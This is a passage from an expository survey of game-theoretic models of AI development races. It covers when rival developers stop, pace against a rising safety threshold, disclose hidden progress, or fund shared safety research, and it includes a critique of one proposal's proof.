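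Tan also predicts that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable accident) would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. This prediction holds if the accident changes only what developers believe about *D*. But developers might also learn from the accident that their systems are less safe than they thought. In the earlier example, lowering *q* from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the preemption threshold to about 6.7, because a leader is then less likely to end up with anything of value.

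### Racing until someone stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Once its rival has stopped, a firm that keeps advancing for another moment raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. It should therefore stop when the hazard rate, the risk of that loss per unit of time, reaches the growth rate of its profit. The discount rate does not affect this rule, because the firm collects profits during that moment whether or not it stops.

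Suppose, for example, that the firms divide a fixed flow of profit in proportion to e*ᵗ*, where *t* is each firm's years of progress, and the hazard is 0.1*t* a year. A firm's profit then grows at a rate equal to its rival's share. A firm that is level with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 50% a year. A firm whose rival never started stops after about 1.6 years, when the rival's share has fallen to 16% and the hazard has risen to 16% a year.

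Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see immediately when a rival stops, the leading technology ends up between two limits in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The lower limit is the point at which this near-monopolist would stop, here about 1.6. The last firm still advancing faces a rival that has made at least as much progress as one that never started, so it has at least as much to gain from going on as the near-monopolist does. The firms cannot stay below the lower limit by stopping together earlier. If both planned to stop at the start, either could continue alone to 1.6 and take about 84% of the profit, at a 12% risk of disaster.

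The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it always wrongly expected its rival to advance no further. While the two are tied, such a firm thinks it can increase its profit by 50% a year, so it continues until the hazard reaches 50%, at *t* = 5. Real firms never continue past this point. Here a firm would stop if its rival had stopped, so either firm can end the danger by stopping first. If it continues instead, it takes a risk that would not be worthwhile even if its rival had stopped, and its actual rival may keep advancing.

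The main difference from Tan's model is that here the rival sees a developer stop and has its own reasons to follow. In Tan's model the rival goes ahead, so a developer that holds back leaves the danger in place. The stop's permanence helps because the second firm to stop knows that the first cannot take advantage of it by resuming.

The firms still do badly. Reaching the upper limit of 5 would carry a 71% risk of disaster. In this example they stop earlier, because each would rather stop first, which makes its rival stop sooner, than continue to the limit. With a discount rate of 10%, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops at about 3 and the other at about 3.6. The later firm gets about 64% of the profit, and the risk of disaster is 47%. Total profit is fixed, so the firms together gain nothing from the race. If both had stopped at the start, each would have half the profit and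 no risk.

Greater danger shortens the race. If the hazard were 0.2*t*, the lower limit would fall to about 1.2 and the upper one to about 2.5. Fiercer competition moves the limits in opposite directions. Suppose the hazard stayed at 0.1*t* but the shares were proportional to e²*ᵗ*, so that a given lead brought a larger share. The upper limit would rise to 10, because a firm level with its rival would have more to gain from pulling ahead. The lower limit would fall to about 1.3, because a firm already far ahead would have less left to win.

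The upper limit also depends only on the danger that one firm creates alone. If two advancing firms were twice as dangerous as one, the limit in the example would still be 5, because it comes from the choice of a firm whose rival has already stopped.

### When news of a stop arrives late

The upper limit depends on each firm seeing immediately when its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still advancing or has already stopped. A firm that has stopped loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out.

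In their example, each firm starts with a profit of 1 a year and discounts future profits at 10% a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25%. The hazard is constant at 1 a year, so a race lasts a year on average before disaster. If both firms stop at once, each gets a total discounted payoff of 10. If neither ever stops, each gets about 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets about 0.74.

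With immediate detection, both firms stop at once in every equilibrium. If detection takes 15 years or more on average, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, which leads to certain disaster. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind, and the benefit of its rival's eventual response would be too distant and uncertain to make up for that.

The limit is as long as fifteen years because racing is so bad in this example. It would still be about five years if the hazard were only just above 50%. Impatience matters more. With a discount rate of 50% and the original hazard, an average delay of three years is enough to sustain a race to ruin.

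With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would rather stop second than first. Suppose the average detection delay is one year. If one firm stops and its rival stops only on finding out, the first firm's expected payoff is about 4.7 and the rival's is about 6.9. Each would get 10 if they stopped together, but if they fail to do so, each may wait for the other to stop first, which economists call a war of attrition.

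The wait is short if each firm quickly learns that the other has stopped. A firm benefits from stopping second because it gains ground before it learns that its rival has stopped, and a shorter delay reduces that gain. The harm from continuing to race together does not shrink. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a condition on how profits and hazard behave late in the race, the firms' expected overshoot past the upper limit falls roughly in proportion to the average delay once detection is fast enough.

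### Doubt about the rival

So far each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Now suppose each firm may instead be a "crazy" type that never stops. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. The same calculation applies to a rival that is rational but does not believe in the danger.

If the average delay is two years and the other numbers stay the same, there are three cases:

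- With trust below about 9%, no rational firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With trust between about 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
- With trust above about 17%, rational firms can still stop at once, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still both hold out, but the probability of this has a limit that falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust it is at most about 4%.

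The last case has a limit because a firm that thought its rival very likely to hold out would do better to stop first. The required levels of trust are low because racing is so dangerous here. A firm that stops while its rival never does loses only about 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74, whereas ending the race is worth many times that.

At some levels of trust, faster detection makes stopping impossible before it starts to help, because it affects the two ways of stopping differently. Firms can stop together at an agreed time, but each is then tempted to continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival will notice and follow. Faster detection reduces what the first firm loses by doing so.

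The table shows what each way of stopping gains if the rival is rational. If trust is about 8%, the odds are 11 to 1 that the rival will never stop. Stopping loses 0.44 against a rival that never stops, so it is worthwhile only if the gain against a rational rival is at least 11 × 0.44, or about 4.8.

| Average delay | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for confirmation | Gain from stopping first instead of racing forever | Result at 8% trust |
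|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.4 | Firms can stop together |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Rational firms never stop |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | One firm can stop first |

At this level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping is possible when the average detection delay is above about 2.3 years or below about seven months, but not in between. At six months, their limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%, and even with instant detection it is about 30%. If trust is below about 5%, neither firm will stop first, however fast detection is.

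Tan also thinks monitoring could help at one stage and hurt at another, but for a different reason. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to work on safety. But a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan does not derive this argument from his equations, which don't include monitoring.

### Risks that remain after stopping

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that existing technology is safe once firms stop advancing. If a dangerous system instead stays dangerous for as long as it exists, stopping keeps the risk from growing but does not remove the risk already present. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then compares the growth of its profit with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard its technology has already created, λ′ is the rate at which further progress raises it, and *r* is the discount rate.

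In this version, a severe but constant hazard gives no reason to stop. A higher existing hazard can even prolong the race, since firms that expect disaster soon have less future profit to protect. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and one more step would add a permanent hazard of one percentage point a year. That step reduces the value of a firm's future profits by about 9% if there was no hazard before, but by only about 2% if the hazard was already 40% a year.

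The upper limit also depends on stopping being permanent. If a firm could resume, the threat of resuming might keep its rival racing past the limit or allow both to stop well before it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause and resume.

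## When developers can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. Safety knowledge also improves over time, so restraint no longer requires a halt. Firms can keep developing without danger as long as they don't outpace that knowledge.

### A race against a moving threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability *A*ᵢ grows at that speed. A safety threshold *X* marks the highest capability that current safety knowledge can support. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The firms face no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, they face a hazard λ of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leading capability is above the threshold.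 It can be constant above the threshold or rise with the distance, but not at an increasing rate.

As before, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). In the paper's main numerical example, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate *r* is 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a decade, a firm that advances alone at full speed increases its profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10% a year, and the discount rate is 30% a year.

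Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed, and each firm's profit grows at α − β, or 10% a year. Under *pacing*, two firms that start level at the threshold both advance at speed *g*. They stay exactly at the threshold, never face any danger, and see their profits grow at *g*(α − β), or 5% a year. Per unit of current profit, the two are worth

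pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

if the hazard is constant. In the example, pacing is worth 0.4, which is four years of a firm's current profit. With a hazard of 0.7, or 7% a year, racing is worth about 3.7 years of profit. Ten years of such a race carry a 50% chance of disaster, but the firms value it only 7% less than pacing, because they discount heavily and racing makes profits grow faster.

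If the hazard rises as the race goes on, the formula uses the *effective hazard* λₑ. This is the constant hazard that would give a firm starting at the threshold the same value from racing forever as the rising hazard does.

### How pacing holds without a memory of broken promises

Two firms, A and B, are level at the threshold and pacing. If A speeds up, B sees the change at once and speeds up too, because its strategy is to race whenever it is behind. Both firms have the same top speed, so A never gets ahead. In effect, A can choose only between pacing together and racing together. B responds to the current gap and not to A's past conduct, so this is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

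The same strategies also determine what firms do from other starting points. Level firms below the threshold race up to it, and level firms slightly above it pause until safety catches up. Firms too far above it race forever, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and would still be exposed to disaster. With a constant hazard of 7% a year, the firms in the example will wait at most about eight months for safety to catch up. A race takes them beyond that point in another eight months or so, after which both would rather keep racing than go back.

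A firm that is strictly behind always races until it catches up. The leader chooses whether to keep racing or *accommodate*, which means letting the follower draw level so that both can pace from then on. The leader loses its advantage if it accommodates, so it is less willing to do so when its lead is large. If the leader is at the threshold and the hazard is 7%, it accommodates only if its lead is less than about one year of full-speed progress. At 9%, the limit rises to nearly three years.

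### Three ranges of danger

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, or 5% and 10% a year.

| Effective hazard | Both firms race in every situation | Level firms pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 5% to 10% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 10% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

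The lower cutoff comes from a firm that abandons pacing and races forever. If A always goes at full speed, B cannot make the leading technology any more advanced than A makes it, so the hazard is the same whatever B does. The worst B can do is to race too and reduce A's profit. A is therefore sure of at least the value of joint racing. If that is more than the value of joint pacing, no response by B can hold A back. From the two formulas, this happens when

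λₑ < (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the hazard that the firms avoid when both pace, and the right-hand side is the profit growth that each gives up, which is 5% a year here.

Below this cutoff, both firms prefer the race to pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 4% a year, racing is worth about 4.2 years of profit and pacing is worth 4.0, even though the race has a 33% chance of ending in disaster within ten years.

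To find the upper cutoff, suppose that B never slows down and A considers doing so. If A is level with B, slowing down achieves nothing, because B's system alone then determines the danger. If A is ahead and at the threshold, it can pace for a while in complete safety and start racing again before B catches up. Pacing slows the growth of A's profit by (1 − *g*)α, or 10% a year, and B's progress reduces A's profit just as much as before. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is above 10%. Above that cutoff, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm ahead at the threshold would slow down.

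The cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down together with its rival avoids some of the harm from the rival's progress. This benefit equals (1 − *g*)β, which is also the width of the middle range, where the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The range widens as each firm's progress does more harm to the other. If that progress did no harm (β = 0), the range would disappear, and whether firms raced would depend only on the hazard.

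### A leader that slows down alone

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 9% a year, in which the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead equal to a year of full-speed progress. If the leader slows to half speed while its rival races, the rival catches up in two years.

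If the rival will keep racing after it catches up, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by pacing until then and racing afterward, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. Pacing gives the leader two years of safety, but the loss of its lead slightly outweighs that benefit. If both firms instead pace once they are level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader, clearly more than racing from the start.

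Both kinds of follower race to catch up, so the leader has to give up its whole lead before it learns which kind it faces. With these payoffs, slowing down is still the better choice if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace after drawing level. A mistaken slowdown lowers the leader's value by only about 1.5%, because the leader can start racing again.

That figure depends on the size of the lead and on the hazard. At a constant hazard of 7%, a leader with the same one-year advantage would keep racing even if it were certain its rival would pace later. The pacing strategies are still an equilibrium at that hazard, but from this starting point they lead to a permanent race.

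### Faster safety, greater danger and patience

Faster safety research has two opposite effects on the incentive to race. Racing becomes less dangerous because firms outrun safety more slowly. But pacing also becomes faster, so firms that choose it give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first under their assumption about how the hazard rises. With a constant hazard of 7% and the example's values of α and β, racing is the only equilibrium if safety advances at less than 30% of the firms' top speed. Between 30% and 65%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 65%, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

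Safety research can backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model because it makes a given deployment less risky. In the model discussed here, it raises the highest level of capability that carries no risk, which increases the reward for staying within that limit.

A higher hazard also favours pacing as an equilibrium, even though a firm above the threshold is exposed while it waits for safety to catch up. Firms do not always respond to danger by pausing at once, however. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff, and a leader already above the threshold does best to race a little further before it pauses for its rival.

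Patience favours pacing only if the hazard rises during the race. The effective hazard is an average of the hazards a racing firm would face over time, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later, higher ones. In the leader's example, where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is 9% a year at a discount rate of 30%. It would be about 11% at a discount rate of 20%, above the upper cutoff, and about 4.7% at a discount rate of 70%, below the lower cutoff. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs, because a patient firm places more value on both the future it would lose in a disaster and the extra growth from racing.

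### Strategies that depend on the past

Firms could also enforce pacing with the grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh study this for a wide class of profit functions, including ones that differ between the two firms, assuming the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Permanent pacing can then be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability level the firms will pass through, each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing.

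With the exponential profits of the main model, this gives the same lower cutoff. Retaliation for past conduct therefore does not widen the range in which firms can pace, although it greatly widened the scope for restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a developer that raced got a year's head start before anyone could respond, whereas here the rival responds immediately, so a firm gains nothing before the punishment begins. In the general version, pacing fails if either firm would rather race at any point along the way.

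Below the lower cutoff, level firms cannot pace forever in any equilibrium, but they might do something other than race at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out only if firms are also impatient enough, with

*r* + λₑ > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

In the example the right-hand side is 5, so at a hazard of 4% a year the discount rate would have to be above 46%. The condition is needed because unequal firms can earn more in total than equal ones. The firms' combined profit rate is about 5.4 if both have a capability of 1, compared with about 7.8 if one has a capability of 1 and the other 0. Patient firms might therefore agree to let one pull ahead for a time.

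Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium of this kind in the middle range. The firms take turns, with one racing while the other stands still, and any departure from this pattern starts a permanent race. If the hazard is constant and *r* + λ is less than α, both firms earn more than they would by pacing. A discount rate of 12% a year and a hazard of 7% would meet this condition. Each turn takes the leading technology past the safety threshold, so an agreement that benefits both firms can still risk a disaster, even when the disaster would destroy them too.

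The paper's last result of this kind shows that two level firms cannot always be trapped in a race when hazards are very high. Although neither firm can reduce the danger by slowing down while the other goes on, a firm that pauses gives its rival the lead. The rival then controls the danger alone and has its own reasons to hold back, which protects the firm that paused. If *r* > α and *g* > 0.5, this protection guarantees each firm a minimum payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which limits how much risk the firms can run.

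The guarantee is weak at moderate hazards. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.9, the paper's formula guarantees a firm more than it would get from racing only if the constant hazard is above about 140% a year, which means a disaster would arrive in less than nine months on average. The upper cutoff in that case is 2% a year. Between these two rates, racing in every situation is not an equilibrium, but neither the main theorem nor this guarantee rules out an equilibrium in which level firms race. A stronger proof might rule one out for part of this range.

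### Progress that rivals cannot see

All these results assume that each firm always sees the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays inside the firm for a fixed period *L* before deployment. The model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

When progress is hidden, a firm can gain a head start that it could not gain under instant observation. If A secretly starts to race, B keeps pacing for a period *L* because it still sees only models that A built earlier. B races too once it finds out, but by then A has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, the difference between the two speeds multiplied by the time A went unnoticed. B can never close this gap because both firms now advance at top speed.

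With a constant hazard, A's payoff from secret racing is

(1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*) × (value of joint racing),

where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ. This is a weighted average of two values. One is 1/*k*, the value of racing against a rival that never finds out, and the other is the value of racing against a rival that responds at once. As the lag grows, more weight falls on the first. With a hazard of 7% a year, *k* is 2.2, so racing is worth about 4.5 years of profit if B never finds out and 3.7 if B responds at once. Pacing is worth 4.0. Secret racing becomes the better choice when e^(−2.2*L*) falls below 0.648, which happens at an *L* of about 0.197, or two years. At that lag, A's lead amounts to about a year of full-speed progress, and it raises A's profit by about 10% for as long as the race lasts.

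The longest lag at which developers can sustain pacing depends strongly on the hazard. The table uses the same formula, and pacing is worth 4.0 years of profit in every row.

| Constant hazard | Value of joint racing, in years of profit | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.2 | None |
| 6% | 3.8 | 11 months |
| 7% | 3.7 | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 3.4 | 6.1 years |
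| 10% or more | 3.3 or less | Any |

If racing alone carries a hazard of 10% a year or more, a firm whose rival paces would rather pace too, because the hazard is at least as large as the 10% a year that racing would add to its growth. No threat is needed to keep the firm pacing, so nobody needs to observe whether it does.

If the firms start level, both firms racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and hazard, because neither can reduce the danger while the other races. Shorter lags therefore make pacing possible without guaranteeing it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator.

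Such disclosure reveals a firm's progress to a rival, but not the findings behind it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers going further, with an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all labs work from one shared frontier. Each lab then bears all the hazard that its own research adds. In practice, releases come late and leave some research private, and foreign rivals can use them too.

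Fudenberg and Koh treat observation as free, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that must pay for it. Monitoring has to be intensive enough to deter a secret advance but cheap enough that each country still gains from the agreement. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, voluntary cooperation ends. A faster response to violations makes the agreement last longer, and the threat to restart development has to be credible, as it is in the pacing equilibrium. In this model, technology also spreads more slowly as the follower gets closer to a paused leader, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's follower catches up at full speed. A pause can therefore last longer than the size of the lead suggests.

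### Two firms, a known risk and free safety research

In the version with a lag, an undeployed model is harmless however capable it is. If models were dangerous as soon as they were built, a firm racing in secret would face the added danger before it earned any added profit, so secret racing would be less attractive. Pacing would then have to limit internal models as well as deployed ones.

Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how the hazard rises beyond it. If they disagreed, the less worried firm could start a race, as in the RAND model. In the example, one firm estimating the hazard at 4% a year would be enough to start a race.

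The hazard may also change too quickly for one number to describe it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month period of rapid progress and scales the hazard so that developing at full speed gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end, about 250 times as high. These figures show how a race could look acceptable for most of its length and become extremely dangerous in its last months, but they follow from the assumed 75%, so they are not evidence about the real danger.

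With only two firms, each knows whose progress to match and who has broken the pattern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models several labs, any of which can cause the catastrophe. As labs are added, each may devote a smaller share of its resources to research, but total risk still rises in the paper's calibrated cases. The paper also includes a commercial prize that depends on when each lab arrives. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such prize, so a lead raises a firm's profit but never stops its rival from retaliating.

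Finally, the threshold rises at the rate *g* even if neither firm advances, and nobody pays for the research behind it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, some safety research needs computing power, and the lab at full speed gives it 5% of the total, compared with 50% for capability research and 45% for customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.65 would increase the value of pacing from 4.0 to about 4.3 years of profit for each firm, but neither firm can fund the faster safety research this would require.

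## Safety as a shared investment and the claim of network effects

Real developers have to fund safety research, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, and several could fund it together. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that such shared work has *network effects*, meaning that it becomes more useful to each member as more members join, as a telephone network does. Each developer that joined would then give the next a stronger reason to join, so cooperation might grow out of self-interest. Whether it does depends mainly on what developers can get without joining.

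### Who enjoys the benefit

A *public good* benefits people who did nothing to provide it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is a public good because any rival developer can use it. A *club good*, such as a library of test results that only the five developers who keep it can read, benefits only those who take part.

Suppose that five developers can join a safety programme, and that each participant adds 1 to the benefit of every participant, including itself. A developer that stays out gets 3.5. One that joins alone gets 1, but one that joins three others gets 4, so joining is better than staying out if at least three others join. No developer gains by switching alone when all five are in and get 5 each, or when all are out and get 3.5 each. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, which makes this an assurance game with five players. If a developer thinks each rival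 has the same chance of joining, its expected benefit is higher from joining only when that chance is above 62.5%.

Here the decisions to join are *strategic complements*, meaning each developer's incentive to join rises when others join. Their choices also depend on the value of staying out. If staying out is worth 6, nobody joins, because joining is worth only 5 even when everyone does it. If staying out is worth 0.5, joining is a dominant strategy. The network effect is equally strong in all three cases, since each new participant always adds 1.

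A general result about games with complements (*supermodular* games) has the same limitation. Under standard conditions, such a game has an equilibrium with the most participation and one with the least. The result doesn't guarantee that anyone cooperates, even in the equilibrium with the most participation. When staying out is worth 6, the two equilibria are the same, and nobody joins the programme.

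If outsiders also benefit from the programme, a developer that stays out gets 3.5 plus 1 for each participant. By joining, it adds 1 to its own benefit but gives up 3.5, so it loses 2.5 however many others have joined. Staying out is therefore dominant, although all five developers would be better off with a full programme (5 each) than with none (3.5 each). The programme still becomes more valuable as it grows, but the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma because outsiders gain as much from that growth as members do.

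Most safety work probably falls in between. If outsiders get a share ℓ of the programme's benefit, a developer whose four rivals have all joined gets 5 by joining and 3.5 + 4ℓ by staying out. Full participation is an equilibrium only if ℓ is at most 37.5%.

The shared risk of a disaster does not by itself give a developer a reason to join a safety club. If joint research makes the members' systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, a developer that stayed out is safer too, and the members cannot exclude it from that benefit. They can withhold research results, computing power or the models themselves, so the incentive to join comes from benefits like these, which may have little to do with safety.

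### Contributions that matter only near a threshold

Some joint efforts achieve nothing until enough people take part. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses this idea to explain why voluntary ethics guidelines for AI seem to change so little. An earlier survey had counted at least 84 such guidelines.

In the model, researchers work in groups such as laboratories. A researcher who follows the guidelines gives up a fraction *c* of an initial endowment. If enough members of the group follow them, nobody loses anything more. If too few do, with probability *r* everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. Members who ignore the guidelines also avoid this loss when enough others follow them, so safety is a public good with a threshold.

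For example, a group of five might need three followers, with an endowment of 1, a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss *rm* of 0.5. A researcher who expects exactly two colleagues to follow the guidelines gets 0.9 by following them and 0.5 by ignoring them. With any other number of followers among the colleagues, the researcher's choice doesn't change whether the group succeeds, so following the guidelines wastes the 0.1. If everyone decides once and at the same time, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have either no followers or exactly three. Participation encourages more participation up to the threshold and discourages it after that.

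LaCroix and Mohseni then draw groups at random from a population of 100 and let researchers imitate each other, favouring those who earn more. The share of researchers who follow the guidelines grows when *rm*, multiplied by the chance that one person's contribution decides the group's success, exceeds *c*. If this share is *x*, that chance in a group of five is 6*x*²(1 − *x*)². With the numbers above, and ignoring random changes of behaviour, the share falls to zero if it starts below about 24% and settles at about 76% if it starts higher.

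Group size makes a large difference. In a group of 20 that needs ten followers, the chance of being decisive is never more than about 18%. At the same cost and risk, that chance would have to be at least 20% for cooperation to spread, so cooperation dies out from any starting point. A higher threshold also makes cooperation harder to sustain. A mixture of followers and non-followers may be stable in principle, but the population almost never reaches it or stays there.

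LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small and decentralised groups, voluntary membership, low costs and a few modest rules at a time. They apply this advice to UNESCO, which was then drafting a recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states. They write that once a critical mass has signed, the system's inertia increases the benefit of joining. The payoffs in their model support this only up to a point, because a contribution loses its value when success is already likely.

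The advice about small groups is also hard to apply to an AI race. Small groups do well in the model because a group that fails harms only itself. If a disaster would reach everyone, all developers belong to one group, however many separate agreements they sign. But if the race is between a handful of leading developers, that group is still small, which in the model is some reason for optimism if each developer believes that its own participation could decide the outcome.

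### Young's proposal and its proof

Young wants to give developers something valuable that they would lose by leaving. They would register projects in advance, deploy systems in stages and face automatic sanctions for violations. The central mechanism is a shared pool of model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and checkpoints (versions saved during training). As the pool grows, losing access to it would hurt a developer more.

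The paper describes the result in two incompatible ways. In one passage, cooperation is the dominant strategy for any developer that wants to stay at the cutting edge. In another, the mechanisms turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which mutual cooperation is the rational equilibrium. In the example with five developers, joining is dominant only if staying out is worth less than 1, while a value between 1 and 5 gives a coordination game. The coordination game seems the better description, because a leading developer gains little by joining an empty pool. In that game, it is also an equilibrium for every developer to stay out.

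Young revised the paper in February 2026. The original version, from January 2025, backs the proposal with a theorem that does not establish it. Whether a developer cooperates or defects affects neither the equations for the developers' progress nor their payoffs. Taken literally, the model gives a developer the same payoff whatever it chooses, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. A developer also loses nothing by sharing in this model, although reluctance to give rivals something valuable is the obvious obstacle to a shared pool.

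The theorem's conditions make matters worse. There are three, and the first and third together imply

μβ > ξ > λα,

where μβ is a developer's gain from cooperating in one round, λα is its gain from defecting and ξ is the punishment term. Cooperation therefore pays better than defection within a single round. A game like this has no dilemma, and developers need neither patience nor the threat of retaliation to cooperate.

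The grim-trigger threshold for the discount factor is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). Suppose that cooperating pays *R* = μβ = 3, defecting pays *T* = λα = 1 and the punishment term ξ is 2. If a punished developer receives ξ, so that *P* is 2, the formula gives (1 − 3)/(1 − 2) = 2, which is higher than any discount factor can be. The formula fails here because it assumes that defecting pays more than being punished. If a punished developer instead loses ξ, the formula gives (1 − 3)/(1 + 2), which is negative, so even a developer with no interest in the future would cooperate. On either reading, the discount factor does not affect whether a developer cooperates.

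The most damaging omission is that none of the theorem's conditions includes φ, the January 2025 model's coefficient for complementarity. The theorem would be the same if φ were zero and shared safety work had no network effects, so it cannot be evidence that network effects make cooperation worthwhile.

The proof sketch relies on the folk theorem and cites perfect monitoring, but the model assumes that developers detect 80% of violations. This further inconsistency is easier to repair. In the earlier example of two developers with a discount factor of 0.9, an 80% yearly chance of detection can sustain restraint if false alarms happen in fewer than about 34% of years.

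Young calls the framework a first sketch and names several weaknesses. Developers may not put survival ahead of short-term gains. A laboratory could train a compact model below the detection threshold and scale it up quickly after a pause. Rival blocs could form, for instance around the United States and China, and the proposal barely covers new entrants. These worries about applying the theorem are reasonable, but they would remain even if its proof were sound.

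### A version in which sharing matters

A sound version needs a real temptation to defect and a punishment whose strength depends on the network effect. The five-developer club can supply both. Suppose each member receives φ a year for every developer that shares its work, so full cooperation is worth 5φ. A member can secretly stop sharing but keep using the pool and its own work, which gives it an extra *d* a year, perhaps because its rivals no longer learn from it. Each year the others detect this with probability *q* and expel the member for good, after which it gets 3.5 a year.

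With a discount factor δ, secret defection gains *d* now and risks a yearly loss of 5φ − 3.5 from next year onwards. Sharing is an equilibrium if

*d* ≤ (5φ − 3.5) × δ*q*/(1 − δ).

At φ = 1, δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the club can withstand a temptation of up to 10.8 a year. If φ falls to 0.8, the limit drops to 3.6. At φ = 0.7, membership is worth no more than staying out, so the threat of expulsion deters nobody. Impatience also weakens the club. If φ is 1 but the discount factor δ is 0.5, the limit is only 1.2.

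In this version, the network effect makes cooperation easier to sustain because an expelled developer loses more. It would not start the club, since a developer that expects nobody else to share still prefers 3.5 to φ. As with two developers, the prospect of forgiveness could also weaken the threat of expulsion, because each remaining member would gain φ a year if the offender returned and shared again.

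### Members who want to keep others out

The club example also assumes that members welcome newcomers. In a race they may not, because a pool that helps all members equally leaves their relative positions unchanged.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) assume that each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. Applying this rule to a hypothetical pool of *m* developers shows the problem. Suppose that each member of the pool has a performance of *m*, while a developer working alone has a performance of 1.

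| Members in the pool | Each member's chance of winning | Each outsider's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 27% | 9% |
| 4 | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | – |

Outsiders always want to join, and their position worsens as the pool grows. But the first two members do best if they admit nobody else. If all five join, each has the same 20% chance of winning as at the start, and all have much more powerful systems. Members who care only about winning would therefore form a small bloc, one of the outcomes Young fears. They might still admit everyone if they cared enough about avoiding a disaster and could make membership conditional on precautions.

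Sharing weights also brings developers closer together in capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a competitor close behind forces the leader to cut back on safety. Jensen and colleagues similarly find that when more capable systems are much harder to make safe, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both developers to cut corners, and helping the stronger one is better for safety.

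### Safety gains spent on speed

Even if developers solve all these problems and their joint research succeeds, the systems they deploy may be no safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values, and every company and government learns how to do it. Several years later, the deployed systems are as risky as before, because companies have used the discovery to build more powerful systems rather than safer ones.

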